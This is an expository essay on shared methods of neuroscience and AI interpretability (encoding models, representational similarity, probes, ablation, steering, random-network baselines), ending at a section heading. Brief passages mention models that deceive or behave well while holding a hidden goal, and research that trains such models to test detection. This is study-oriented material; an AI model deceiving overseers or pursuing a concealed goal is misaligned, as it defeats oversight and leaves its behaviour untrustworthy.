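# Testing Claims About AI Cognition with Methods Shared Between Brains and Neural Networks

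## The methods that brain research and AI research share, and what they are asked to prove

Brains and artificial neural networks both consist of many simple units that pass signals to one another. A researcher can measure these units and still not know what their activity represents or why it leads to one action rather than another. Neuroscientists have worked on this problem for decades. AI researchers ran into it when trained networks grew to millions and then billions of parameters, and they borrowed heavily from neuroscience. Some leading figures in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to recover the algorithms inside a trained network, have called it the neuroscience of artificial networks. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) matches ten families of neuroscience methods with counterparts in interpretability.

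Neuroscientists now use language models to predict brain scans, and AI researchers use tools first built to study brains to search language models for emotions, lies and goals. The findings can be hard to compare because the same claim can have several meanings, each needing different evidence. For example, "the model processes language like the brain" may mean that researchers used the model to predict a scan, that the model and the brain carry the same information, or that they compute in the same way.

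### Recording from a brain and reading a network

Most human studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by several seconds. The scanner divides the brain into small boxes called voxels, about 100,000 in a typical scan. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) points out that a voxel of 27 cubic millimetres gives the average activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons. Electrodes can record single neurons at millisecond resolution, but only where a surgeon has implanted them, so such recordings in humans come largely from patients with epilepsy.

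Researchers read a network by copying the numbers it computes. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and give each token a list of numbers called a vector. Dozens of layers then process the vectors in sequence. Part of each layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, so that "bat" loses its animal features if "baseball" came before it. Each layer adds its result to the token's running vector, which researchers call the residual stream, and the last layer turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token. A unit's activation is the value it takes for a given input. In GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, the residual stream holds 2,880 numbers per token at every layer.

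### Encoding models and the noise ceiling

An encoding model predicts brain responses from features of whatever the person saw or heard. The features can be labels that people wrote by hand or the activations of a network that received the same film or story. For each voxel, researchers look for the weights that turn features into responses, usually by ridge regression:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\min_{w}\; \lVert y - Xw \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

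Here $y$ contains the voxel's responses over time, $X$ has a row for each time point and a column for each feature, and $w$ holds one weight per feature. The first term is the squared prediction error, and the second is a penalty on large weights, scaled by $\alpha$. The problem has an exact solution, $\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \alpha I)^{-1} X^\top y$, where $I$ is the identity matrix.

The penalty matters because features usually outnumber measurements. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) uses roughly 78,000 network features per stimulus. At one scan every two seconds, a common rate, collecting that many measurements from one person would take 43 hours. Without a penalty, infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and most of them fail to predict new data. Researchers choose $\alpha$ by cross-validation.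 They hold back each part of the training data in turn and keep the value that best predicts the held-back parts. They also enter each feature several times at different delays because the blood response is slow.

They then test the fitted model on data not used to fit it. The brain score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses on that data. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026), a study of vision-language models, averages the score over the voxels in a region and then over people, giving one number per model and region. Raw scores are modest. In *Scaling up ridge regression for brain encoding* (2024), with six people who watched the sitcom *Friends*, correlations reached about 0.5 in visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight.

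Part of the shortfall is the scanner's and the brain's fault. If someone watches the same clip twice, a voxel responds somewhat differently each time, and no model of the clip can predict the difference. The noise ceiling is the highest correlation that a perfect model could reach. *Scaling laws for language encoding models in fMRI* (2023) computes it as

$$r_{\max} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{1}{N}\cdot\dfrac{\text{noise variance}}{\text{signal variance}}}}$$

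where $N$ is the number of repeats that go into the average. Suppose the noise in a voxel has three times the variance of the signal. With one presentation the ceiling is $1/\sqrt{1+3} = 0.50$. An encoding model with a raw correlation of 0.30 then has a normalised score of 0.30/0.50 = 0.60. Averaging ten presentations would lift the ceiling to 0.88 and the same model's raw correlation to about 0.53, and the normalised score would still be 0.60.

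That 0.60 is a ratio of correlations, so the share of explainable variance is its square, 0.36. *TRIBE* (2025), an encoding model for whole-brain responses to films, reaches a normalised correlation of 0.54, which its paper equates with 54 percent of the explainable variance. For a region with that score, the share is about 29 percent.

Papers also calculate their ceilings differently. *TRIBE* bases its ceiling on two films that each participant watched twice. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) uses how well the average response of the other listeners matches one listener's. The first method counts anything peculiar to one person as signal and the second counts it as noise, so a value of 0.60 can mean different things in different papers.

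A good prediction score supports only a fairly narrow conclusion. In *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025) conclude from significant prediction that some of the information in the features is also present in the brain activity. In their tutorial data, labels for the objects and actions in silent film clips predicted activity in the higher visual areas that respond to categories, as expected. The labels also predicted activity in early visual areas and motion areas, which have little to do with categories, because certain objects tend to appear with certain kinds of movement. When Dupré la Tour and colleagues fitted the labels together with a second set of features that measured motion directly, the labels contributed to the prediction only in the category areas. A set of features can therefore score well because it correlates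 with other features that were left out of the model.

### Comparing distances instead of units

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) avoids fitting weights. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, describe a representation by the distances between the response patterns that a set of stimuli evokes. Take three photographs, of a dog, a cat and a car. For each pair, compute how different the two patterns are, for instance as one minus their correlation. Do this in a brain region and in two networks, with invented numbers:

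| Pair | Brain region | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog and cat | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| cat and car | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| dog and car | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Network A puts the pairs in the same order as the brain region, so the rank correlation between the two columns is 1. Network B reverses the order, so its rank correlation is −1. Perhaps the dog and the car both stood on grass and B's patterns mostly reflect the background. With only three pairs, one random ordering in six would match the brain perfectly. Real studies need many more stimuli; a hundred give 4,950 pairs.

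Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares only the distances between a system's responses to different pictures, so researchers don't have to decide which unit corresponds to which voxel. This let them compare human fMRI with recordings from single neurons in monkeys, using the same pictures and the same part of the visual system, the inferior temporal cortex. *Representational maps in the brain* treats this comparison as a landmark for the method. Others later applied RSA to artificial networks. The method's weakness is that two systems can agree on which pictures are alike for unrelated reasons, and the distances alone do not reveal those reasons.

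### The tools that read, remove and push

Most of the remaining methods come in pairs.

| Question | In a brain | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Can a classifier tell from the activity what the input was? | decoder | probe |
| What fails when a part is missing? | lesion | ablation |
| What changes when someone adds activity? | stimulation | steering |
| Which parts respond more to one kind of input? | localizer | the same contrast between inputs |
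| Which few features make up the activity? | sparse coding | sparse autoencoder |

To build a decoder, researchers might show people striped patterns at two different angles many times, train a classifier on some of the trials to identify the angle from brain activity, and test it on the rest. If the classifier beats chance, the activity differs between the two angles. A probe is the same kind of classifier, trained on a neural network's activations instead of voxels. Keller and Eisenmann call the two methods "essentially equivalent".

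Ablation means disabling part of a network, for example by setting it to zero, and observing what goes wrong. Negative results need careful interpretation because, as Mineault and colleagues note, networks often contain several copies of the same mechanism, so an unwanted behavior can survive the removal of units that help produce it.

In steering, researchers add a direction to a model's activations. *From Prediction to Understanding* (Serre and Pavlick, 2025) gives the example of a model that receives the word "good". Adding a vector for "antonym" makes it produce "bad", and adding one for "Spanish" makes it produce "bueno". The closest medical equivalent is deep brain stimulation, a routine treatment for Parkinson's disease, though an electrode stimulates whatever tissue is near it. Activation patching, a more exact variant of steering, copies activations from one run of a model into another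 run with a different input.

An AI researcher with a model's weights can read every unit and connection, repeat an input and get the same activations, and change one number while leaving the rest alone. Neuroscientists have no equivalent precision. According to Mineault and colleagues, as of 2024 nearly every neuron in an animal had been recorded only in zebrafish and a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, and the record in mice was about a million neurons at once. Neuroscientists use noise ceilings and long averaging to cope with limited data, a problem interpretability researchers do not have.

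Even with full access to a network, however, researchers still have to work out what its activations mean. Many units in language models respond to several unrelated concepts, and Mineault and colleagues cite estimates that between 0 and 35 percent of units have a single clear meaning. Researchers try to address this problem with sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few active features.

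### Four kinds of claim

Results from these tools support four kinds of claim that differ greatly in strength, and a single experiment can support all four. A predictive claim is that A predicts B. A representational claim is that A and B carry the same information, and a mechanistic claim is that they compute in the same way. A goal claim is that a single system pursues a certain outcome.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B navigate square mazes toward a goal. The model received the whole maze as text and chose one step at a time. The researchers compared it with A*, a standard route-finding algorithm that always finds a shortest path.

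The evidence supports the predictive claim. On 7 by 7 grids, 97.3 percent of the model's moves lay on a shortest path, and on 15 by 15 grids 78.7 percent did, so the route finder can be used to guess the model's next step. But a theory can predict well and still be wrong about the causes of what it predicts. Serre and Pavlick give the example of Ptolemy's astronomy, which forecast the planets accurately using circles upon circles that do not exist. They also describe networks trained on simulated orbits that predicted the orbits well but failed on related physics problems. This suggests that the networks had not learned Newton's laws, even though those laws had generated all their data.

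Testing a claim about what a model represents requires examining its internal activations. To find a route through a maze, a model needs the positions of the walls, the walker and the goal. Arghal and colleagues trained probes to recover these positions from the model's activations just before it began to reason. The best probe labelled around 70 to 76 percent of the squares correctly, and its estimate of the goal's position was off by fewer than two squares on average, even in the largest mazes. The model therefore carries a rough map of the maze, although the walls recovered by the probe were blurred.

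This conclusion is less secure because the probe that worked was a small non-linear network. It scored 75.7 percent on the 11-by-11 grids, while a linear probe scored 39.1 percent. Neuroscientists distrust non-linear decoders because a flexible enough classifier can extract information that the brain could not use. That concern applies only partly to transformers, because their later layers are also non-linear, but nobody has shown that those layers extract the map the way the probe does.

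Linear decoders have a version of the same problem, since they can pick up information that plays no part in what the system does. *Decoding the Brain* (Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein, 2017) discusses an fMRI study in which a classifier identified the direction of motion with 86 percent accuracy from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, but with only 65 percent accuracy from V5/MT+, the area specialised for motion. Someone who went by accuracy would wrongly conclude that V1 was the specialised area. The likely cause is a bias in how V1 voxels respond to different directions, which a classifier can use whether or not the brain does.

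A mechanistic claim therefore needs interventions. If the model uses the map to navigate, altering the map should change its steps in a predictable direction. Arghal and colleagues tested this in preliminary experiments by patching in activations from mazes where the walker or the goal was in a different place. Patching a single layer at the positions where the probe had read the map had no effect. The model's choices changed only when all layers were patched at once, and only at the maze's tokens or the last token before the answer. Replacing the activations in every layer at the maze's tokens is almost the same as giving the model a different maze. The claim that the model uses the map the probe found is still a conjecture, and the claim that it searches for routes as A* does is more speculative.

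Showing that the model has a goal requires another kind of evidence. The probe recovers the goal square, but it also recovers walls, and nobody would infer that the model is pursuing walls. An outcome is a goal only if it guides behavior across new situations. The model should follow the outcome when it moves, find another way to reach it when the old one is blocked, and ignore things that merely resemble it.

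The model passed the first of these tests. Mirroring or rotating a maze, or swapping start and goal, made no significant difference to its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the experimenters removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its moves off the shortest path went toward the key. Where two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67.3 percent of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than without a key (71.4 against 75.5 percent). Arghal and colleagues suspect that it learned from text about games that keys mean progress. The goals "reach the goal square" and "reach the goal square and collect what looks valuable" produce the same moves in a maze with no keys, so only a new situation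 can show which one the model has.

A model's failures are also ambiguous evidence about its goals. On average, 57.9 percent of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the map that the probe decoded, so many of the errors may come from an inaccurate map rather than a missing goal. Safety researchers worry about the reverse case, in which a system has a different goal but behaves well because good behavior serves that goal for now. They want evidence from inside the system because its behavior would look fine.

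### The case for using these tools in AI safety

Mineault and colleagues make the fullest case that neuroscience can help. They use DeepMind's 2018 framework, which sorts safety problems into robustness (safe responses to unexpected inputs), specification (doing what people mean) and assurance (checking that a system works as intended). Their best example for robustness is human perception. In The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, Mineault describes a network that correctly labels a photograph of his dog a chihuahua, but labels it a microwave after someone adds noise too faint for a person to notice. He and his colleagues also concede in their roadmap that people wage wars and fall for manipulation, so they want to copy only selected properties of the brain.

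Two of the eight proposals by Mineault and colleagues concern the methods discussed here. One is to train AI systems on brain data. Developers already train on what people write and which answers they prefer, but these data show what people decided and little about how they decided it. A network can imitate the decisions using a shortcut that fails in unfamiliar cases. Brain recordings contain some information about the process, so they suggest adjusting a model until its internal patterns match the brain activity of people doing the same task, with the match measured by RSA, for example. They see the most promise for judgments that people cannot easily explain, such as those about morality or trust.

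When they wrote, they knew of no clear demonstration relevant to safety, and one attempt to fine-tune language models on fMRI recordings of moral decisions had found no effect, perhaps because there was too little data. They also require that brain data either contain information that behavior cannot reveal or provide more bits per dollar than behavior does. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, and one estimate puts many other kinds of behavior at no more than 10. The highest rate in their survey of brain-reading devices was 16.9 bits per second, from scalp electrodes on people who spelled words by looking at flickering symbols, a setup they consider less relevant to training AI. Implanted electrodes reached 13.3 for speech, and fMRI, which needs an expensive scanner, reached 7.0 for text. But these rates measure how fast a device can recover words or choices, which is a poor guide to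 how much a recording contains about someone's moral judgment. A model that matched the recordings perfectly would support a representational claim, but whether it acted well in a new situation would need a separate test.

Later work has had different aims. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* compares the brain scores of vision-language models with a safety problem, their tendency to give in to a manipulative user. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), which came out of a US National Science Foundation workshop, focuses on what AI cannot yet do well: acting in the physical world, learning without becoming brittle, and running on little energy and data.

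The other proposal, which falls under assurance, is to use neuroscience methods for interpretability. Ordinary testing finds only the problems that testers think to look for. Examining a model's internals might reveal others, or distinguish a model that lacks a fact from one that has it and deceives. Researchers could then correct the fault by steering or ablation. Mineault and colleagues argue for this because neuroscience has a head start of several decades in studying opaque networks, but they acknowledge limits. Many of the field's methods exist to cope with noise and unrecorded neurons. Some of its strongest methods suit networks whose activity loops back on itself, which a transformer's does not in the same way. Interpretability may also have already adopted the most useful ideas. They think applying interpretability methods to neuroscience has had too little attention.

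Brain research's longer experience with these methods is useful only to the extent that the methods gave correct answers, and nobody knows the correct answers for a brain. Researchers can check a method with a known-answer test, in which they apply it to a system whose workings they already know.

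## Methods tested where the answer is known: a microprocessor and artificial networks

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested a wide range of neuroscience methods on a chip whose workings were already known. The chip was the MOS 6502, from 1975, which powered the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. A group called Visual6502 had removed the casing from several chips, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The wiring diagram was good enough to simulate the chip and run the original games on it. Jonas and Kording could therefore see the state of every part at every moment, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, and change any part.

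Computer science students learn that such a chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the circuits that carry it out. For example, to add two numbers held in small stores called registers, it uses an adder, a circuit made of logic gates that each consist of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether neuroscience methods would lead anyone toward this description.

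### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

The games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* took the place of an animal's behaviors. Each behavior was ten seconds of the chip starting up a game, with nobody playing because the simulator was too slow.

For the lesion study, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the game still drew its first picture. All three games needed the same 1,560 transistors. Another 200 were essential to two games and 186 to only one, while a little under half made no difference. The 186 carry out simple operations such as addition, which a game may or may not need while it starts, though researchers might mistake similar cells in a brain for ones devoted to *Donkey Kong* or *Space Invaders*. Testing a fourth game would probably give a different list.

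A tuning curve shows how strongly a neuron responds to different values of a stimulus. Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a spike, the electrical pulse a neuron uses to signal, and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors spiked much more at certain brightness levels, much as neurons in visual cortex respond more to certain patterns. None of the five transistors they present as examples directly helps set brightness. The tuning probably arises because the picture and the chip's workload both change between stages of the game.

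Jonas and Kording applied an algorithm that sorts neurons into types by their wiring. It found several types of transistor, although the chip physically has only one. The groups made some sense, since one contained the transistors that store a digital state. They also averaged the switching within small regions, as a brain electrode does, and applied Granger causality, a test in which X counts as an influence on Y if X's past improves a prediction based on Y's own past. Some of the influences it found were real, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. But in *Donkey Kong* the test linked two parts of the decoder that work independently, and in *Pitfall* it failed to detect the accumulator's obvious effect on the registers. The regional averages also had rhythms like those of a brain, but these were a by-product of the computation.

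Dimensionality reduction summarises the activity of many units as a few patterns over time. Jonas and Kording used six patterns, which gave the most interpretable result, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Both signals matter to the chip, but someone who discovered them would still not know that the chip performs arithmetic or how it does so.

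The results looked plausible because most of them were correct, though limited in scope. Lesions identified the parts a game needs, and dimensionality reduction identified signals that many transistors share. Neither method shows what operation a group of transistors performs on its inputs, which a mechanistic claim requires. The games made this harder to find because each uses many operations at once. Jonas and Kording think the lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation.

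*What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, in Science News, reports that some of the audience accused Jonas of attacking a straw man when he presented the work at MIT. Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, told the magazine that the comparison was misleading because brains respond differently from one moment to the next, have backup circuits and rewire themselves as they learn. Most of these differences should make a brain harder to study than the chip, so they are weak reasons to trust the methods on brains. His stronger objection is that in a brain "the software is the hardware". The 6502 can run any program, so the same transistors serve every game, and a search for parts devoted to one game was bound to fail. A similar search might succeed in a brain area that evolved to do one job.

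Neuroscientists also usually start with a hypothesis, whereas Jonas and Kording started without one. They call their use of the methods naive and concede that they could have looked for adders if they had known that processors contain them. They answer that there are an enormous number of possible theories of the brain, and that the data available to choose among them come from these same methods. The study is therefore evidence against collecting data first and hoping for insight later. It is much weaker evidence about experiments designed to distinguish between two theories, and a single chip cannot show how often a method goes wrong.

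In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) proposes trained networks as better test subjects than a microprocessor. Researchers can make as many as they need, and like brains, the networks consist of units that add up weighted inputs through connections shaped by learning. A network doesn't have to work like a brain as long as it meets the assumptions of the method being tested. For example, a network without rhythms cannot test a method for analysing brain rhythms.

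Lindsay grades each result on four levels: uninterpretable, suggestive, clear enough to guide a new experiment, and confirmed by that experiment. Suppose a network classifies handwritten digits in noisy images, and an analysis splits its activity into one part for the digit and another for the noise. If the split is right, removing the noise part should improve the network's accuracy. Lindsay prefers networks that nobody yet understands, because an analyst who knows the answer may steer the analysis toward it. However, a confirmed prediction shows only that the method worked once, and estimating its error rate requires many cases with known answers.

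### Explanations of systems with nothing to explain

False alarms are easier to count than misses, because a method can be tested for them on any system that lacks the mechanism. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They looked for voxels whose signal differed between photographs and rest, at a threshold of p < 0.001. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, including a cluster inside the brain cavity.

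If all voxels were independent, about eight would pass that threshold by chance, and about 130 would in a typical human scan of 130,000. After Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, no voxel passed, even at a threshold of p = 0.25. Bennett told Live Science, in *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, that the poster was aimed at the minority of researchers who still published uncorrected statistics.

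*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls an explanation a dead salmon if a full analysis produces it from a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. In AI research, that system is usually a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The paper collects many examples. Maps of the pixels behind an image classifier's decision can look sensible even after its weights are randomized. Probes recover information from random networks, sparse autoencoders find readable features in them, and searches for circuits, the small subnetworks that perform a task, can turn up several incompatible ones.

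In the paper's example, a probe on a randomized BERT, an early language model, distinguished positive from negative film reviews better than chance. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so its activations contain some information about the words in the review. A probe can learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews even though the network has not learned anything about sentiment.

The proposed remedy is to compare the trained network with random ones instead of with guessing. Researchers train a probe on the real network and record its score. They then randomize the weights, train a new probe and record that score too, repeating this $B$ times. The p-value is

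$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value of 1/21, or 0.048. The paper applies the test to three probing tasks with 100 random networks each:

- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers beat the random networks.
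- **Geography.** Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The word vectors that enter the first layer already explained about 45 percent of the variance. Random layers reduced this to about 38 percent, while the trained layers improved it slightly.

The sentiment result means that this probe's success is no evidence of anything BERT learned. It does not prove that BERT ignores sentiment, since a probe on averaged activations from 1,000 sentences may not be sensitive enough to detect what the layers add. The geography result still supports a weaker version of the original claim, because much of the map was present before the layers processed the input.

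*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this comparison a low bar. A trained network may contain several mechanisms that each suffice for the same behavior, so several incompatible explanations can fit the evidence equally well, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. Random baselines cannot solve it, because all the explanations may beat them. The paper recommends using more targeted interventions to distinguish between the explanations and, if that fails, publishing all the explanations that fit.

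### Picking the right model from a list

Model-recovery tests measure how well an analysis distinguishes between rival explanations. Researchers generate data from one of several candidate models and check whether the analysis identifies that model. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, did this for encoding models, using a known image-recognition network in place of the brain.

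Han and colleagues used six architectures: three convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image; a transformer; a "mixer" network; and CORnet-S, which has recurrent connections that feed activity back. In each test, one architecture stood in for the brain, and all six were candidate models of it. The candidate with the same architecture as the stand-in was usually trained from a different random start. Using 3,200 images of synthetic objects, they fitted encoding models from the candidates' layers to 3,000 units in each layer of the stand-in. This task was far easier than any brain experiment, because the data had no noise and the correct architecture was among the candidates.

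The right architecture scored highest for most layers, but a wrong one scored highest for several layers in three of the six stand-ins. CORnet-S, for example, was the best match for some layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, so anyone relying on the scores would have inferred feedback that did not exist. Han and colleagues give no overall recovery rate. They also tried centered kernel alignment, a relative of RSA. It ranked the right architecture first for every stand-in, sometimes by a small margin.

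No candidate model is an exact copy of a brain, so Han and colleagues also removed the matching architecture from the candidates. They then tested whether comparisons with 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers would reveal which family the network standing in for the brain belonged to. Across three stand-ins, the difference between the families was not significant in 10 layers with encoding models and in 15 with centered kernel alignment, even though centered kernel alignment had done better when the matching architecture was included. Photographs and realistic objects separated the architectures better than images of texture and noise.

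Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran a test with realistic noise and counted the successes. They replaced human subjects instead of brains. In a public dataset of about 4.5 million judgments, people saw three photographs and chose the odd one out. A vision model can make the same choice from its activations. Let $X$ hold a model's activations, with one row per image, and let $W$ be a matrix of fitted weights. The similarities between images are the entries of $S = XW(XW)^\top$, and the probability that image $a$ is the odd one out among $a$, $b$ and $c$ is

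$$P(a) = \frac{e^{S_{bc}/T}}{e^{S_{ab}/T} + e^{S_{ac}/T} + e^{S_{bc}/T}}$$

The more alike $b$ and $c$ are, the more likely the model is to choose $a$. The constant $T$ sets how random the choices are. Avitan and Golan adjusted $T$ until the simulated answers were as variable as those of people, who matched the majority choice of other participants 67.8 percent of the time.

The researchers fitted 20 models to the human judgments, generated artificial answers from one of them, and then fitted all 20 to those answers from scratch. If the analysis works, the model that produced the answers should predict new ones best. For each dataset size they ran 600 simulations, 30 for each model. Guessing would find the right model 5 percent of the time. The analysis found it in less than 20 percent of simulations with a few thousand trials, less than 50 percent with 100,000, and still less than 80 percent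 with 4.2 million. The errors were also biased toward one model, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, which often predicted best on data that other models had produced.

The fitted weights explain much of the failure. Suppose a network represents each picture with two numbers, a weak one for "animal" and a strong one for "background". A dog on grass is (1, 5), a cat on a sofa is (1, −5), and a car on grass is (−1, 5). The dog is at distance 2 from the car and 10 from the cat, so the network groups pictures by background. If the fit multiplies the first number by 10 and the second by 0.1, the dog is at distance 20 from the car and 1 from the cat. The network now appears to group pictures by kind, as people do, although its own activations have not changed.

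Reshaping every candidate in this way shrinks the differences between them. Avitan and Golan found that models whose distances changed most when fitted to human judgments were the hardest to recover. Testing on new images does not prevent this, because the reshaped distances do predict the new answers. Giving each model the same number of weights did not help either. Restricting or removing the weights made the right model easier to identify but made all the models worse at predicting people's judgments. A researcher who picks the analysis with the best predictions will therefore tend to pick the one that is worst at telling models apart.

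These rates apply to one behavioral task and one set of models, and Avitan and Golan warn against assuming they hold for brain recordings.

### What validation adds to a claim

Bayes' rule shows what such error rates are worth. Let $M$ be the claim that a network contains a certain mechanism, and let $R$ be a positive result from a method that looks for it. Then

$$P(M \mid R) = \frac{P(R \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(R \mid M)\,P(M) + P(R \mid \text{not } M)\,P(\text{not } M)}$$

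Suppose the claim has a probability of 0.2 before the experiment, and the method gives a positive result in 80 percent of cases where the mechanism is present and 40 percent where it is absent. A positive result then raises the probability to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.32), or 0.33. The table compares this method with two improved ones.

| Positive when present | Positive when absent | Probability after a positive result |
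|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 0.33 |
| 100% | 40% | 0.38 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.67 |

Catching every true case barely raises the probability that the claim is true, while cutting false alarms to 10 percent doubles it. Tests on systems without the mechanism are therefore especially valuable for claims that start out improbable. Validation can also lower confidence if the false alarm rate turns out to be higher than people had assumed.

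The false alarm rate depends on what counts as the mechanism being "absent". A probe that beats random networks at the 5 percent level has a false alarm rate of at most 5 percent when the alternative is a random network, and a positive result would then raise the probability that the mechanism is present from 0.2 to 0.80. But for a trained network, the realistic alternative is usually that it learned a different mechanism, and the same probe might then give a false alarm 40 percent of the time. Model-recovery tests use realistic alternatives. If the 20 models in Avitan and Golan's test start out equally probable, the chance that the winner is the right model equals the recovery rate. With 100,000 trials, the winner is wrong more often than it is right.

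### When an error rate carries over from brains to models

Neuroscientists can measure a method's false alarms by scanning a dead salmon or shuffling labels, but they can't measure how often the method finds a real mechanism. AI researchers can build test cases for both, and some have trained models to have a hidden goal. The failures neuroscientists have found are informative about models only if the methods fail in the same way on models.

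A method that works on one kind of data may fail on another, even when the code is the same. In *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) tested methods that draw heat maps showing which parts of an image a network's prediction depends on. They used about 45,000 brain scans and trained networks to predict, for example, the volume of one brain structure, corrected so that only that structure carried information about it. When they cut the structure out of the scans, the predictions failed almost completely, so they knew which region a correct heat map should highlight. Two popular methods, GradCAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, did badly on the scans but well on ordinary photographs. A simpler method, SmoothGrad, was the most accurate on the scans but did comparatively poorly on photographs. Siegel and colleagues attribute the popular methods' failures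 to assumptions that suit photographs, which have distinct objects and sharp edges, but not scans.

An error rate therefore describes how a method performs on a particular kind of system and data. If a method gives 10 percent false alarms on brains, and there is an even chance that the rate on models is 40 percent instead, the rate to use for a model is 25 percent. A positive result then raises the probability that a claim is true from 0.2 to 0.44, instead of to 0.67. The case for using the same rate is strongest when the errors have a known cause that is present in both systems. Scanner noise, for instance, can cause errors in brain data but has no counterpart in a model.

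*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two other causes that brains and models share. One is that a classifier can read information that the system does not use, as happens with object categories in the human visual system and with grammar in language models. The other is compensation for damage. Suddenly silencing one song region in zebra finches disrupts singing, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. In language models, later components partly make up for attention heads that researchers have removed.

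Agreement between methods is weaker evidence when the methods share errors. Philosophers of science call a result robust when methods that rely on different assumptions all support it, but the value of robustness depends on the methods failing for different reasons. If two methods have the 80 and 40 percent rates above and their errors are independent, two positive results raise the probability that the claim is true from 0.2 to 0.50. If the second method is always positive when the first is, the probability rises only to 0.33, as it does with one method. Shared errors can also affect comparisons between brains and models. If a decoder finds a variable in the brain and a probe finds it in a model, each may have detected information that its system never uses, so the match is weak evidence that the two share a mechanism.

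Hu and colleagues argue that researchers should say what operation they think a part performs and design interventions that would give different results if it did something else. They cite work on mice that had to remember a planned movement over a short delay. When experimenters silenced the planning area in one half of the brain, activity there was disrupted but soon recovered. When they silenced both halves, it did not recover before the delay ended. Each half could restore the other, which silencing one side alone could not have revealed. The same design works in a network with suspected backups, where researchers can remove each component separately and then remove them together.

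## Visual cortex: many networks predict the same neurons

When a monkey looks at an object, signals pass from its eyes through a series of brain areas called the ventral stream. Neurons in V1, where the stream enters the cortex, respond to simple patterns such as edges. Neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), near the end of the stream, respond to whole objects and faces. Neuroscientists could model the early areas with hand-built filters but had trouble extending these models to IT and V4, an area in between. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues tried networks trained to recognize objects in photographs. They fitted encoding models that used the networks' units to predict the responses of recorded neurons, and these worked better for V4 and IT than the earlier models had. The networks were not trained on brain data, which suggested that a network and a brain may arrive at similar features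 because they solve the same problem.

Brain-Score, a benchmark introduced in 2018, ranks networks by how well they make this kind of prediction. Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli (2026) follow its procedure in *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity*. They reduce a layer's thousands of units to 25 combinations chosen to predict the neurons, then take the median brain score across neurons.

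The benchmark gradually stopped distinguishing among the better networks. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, cite surveys in which hundreds of models with very different architectures and training predicted high-level visual cortex with correlations within 0.1 of one another. Newer architectures recognize objects much better than older ones, but according to Yerxa and colleagues they predict neurons' responses hardly any better.

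Most networks learn by backpropagation, which sends error signals back through every layer. Neuroscientists generally doubt that a brain could do this. Yerxa and colleagues took AlexNet, a design from 2012, and trained its three stages separately, with no error signal passing between them. This network predicted neurons in V1, V2 and V4 better than an AlexNet trained by backpropagation to recognize objects. But the ordinary AlexNet also predicts these neurons, so predictive success alone cannot show that a network learned the way a brain does.

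The fitting step is part of the reason, since flexible weights can make different networks look alike, as they did in the model-recovery tests. Researchers have responded with stricter tests that change either the standard of comparison or the images.

### Comparing a model with a second brain

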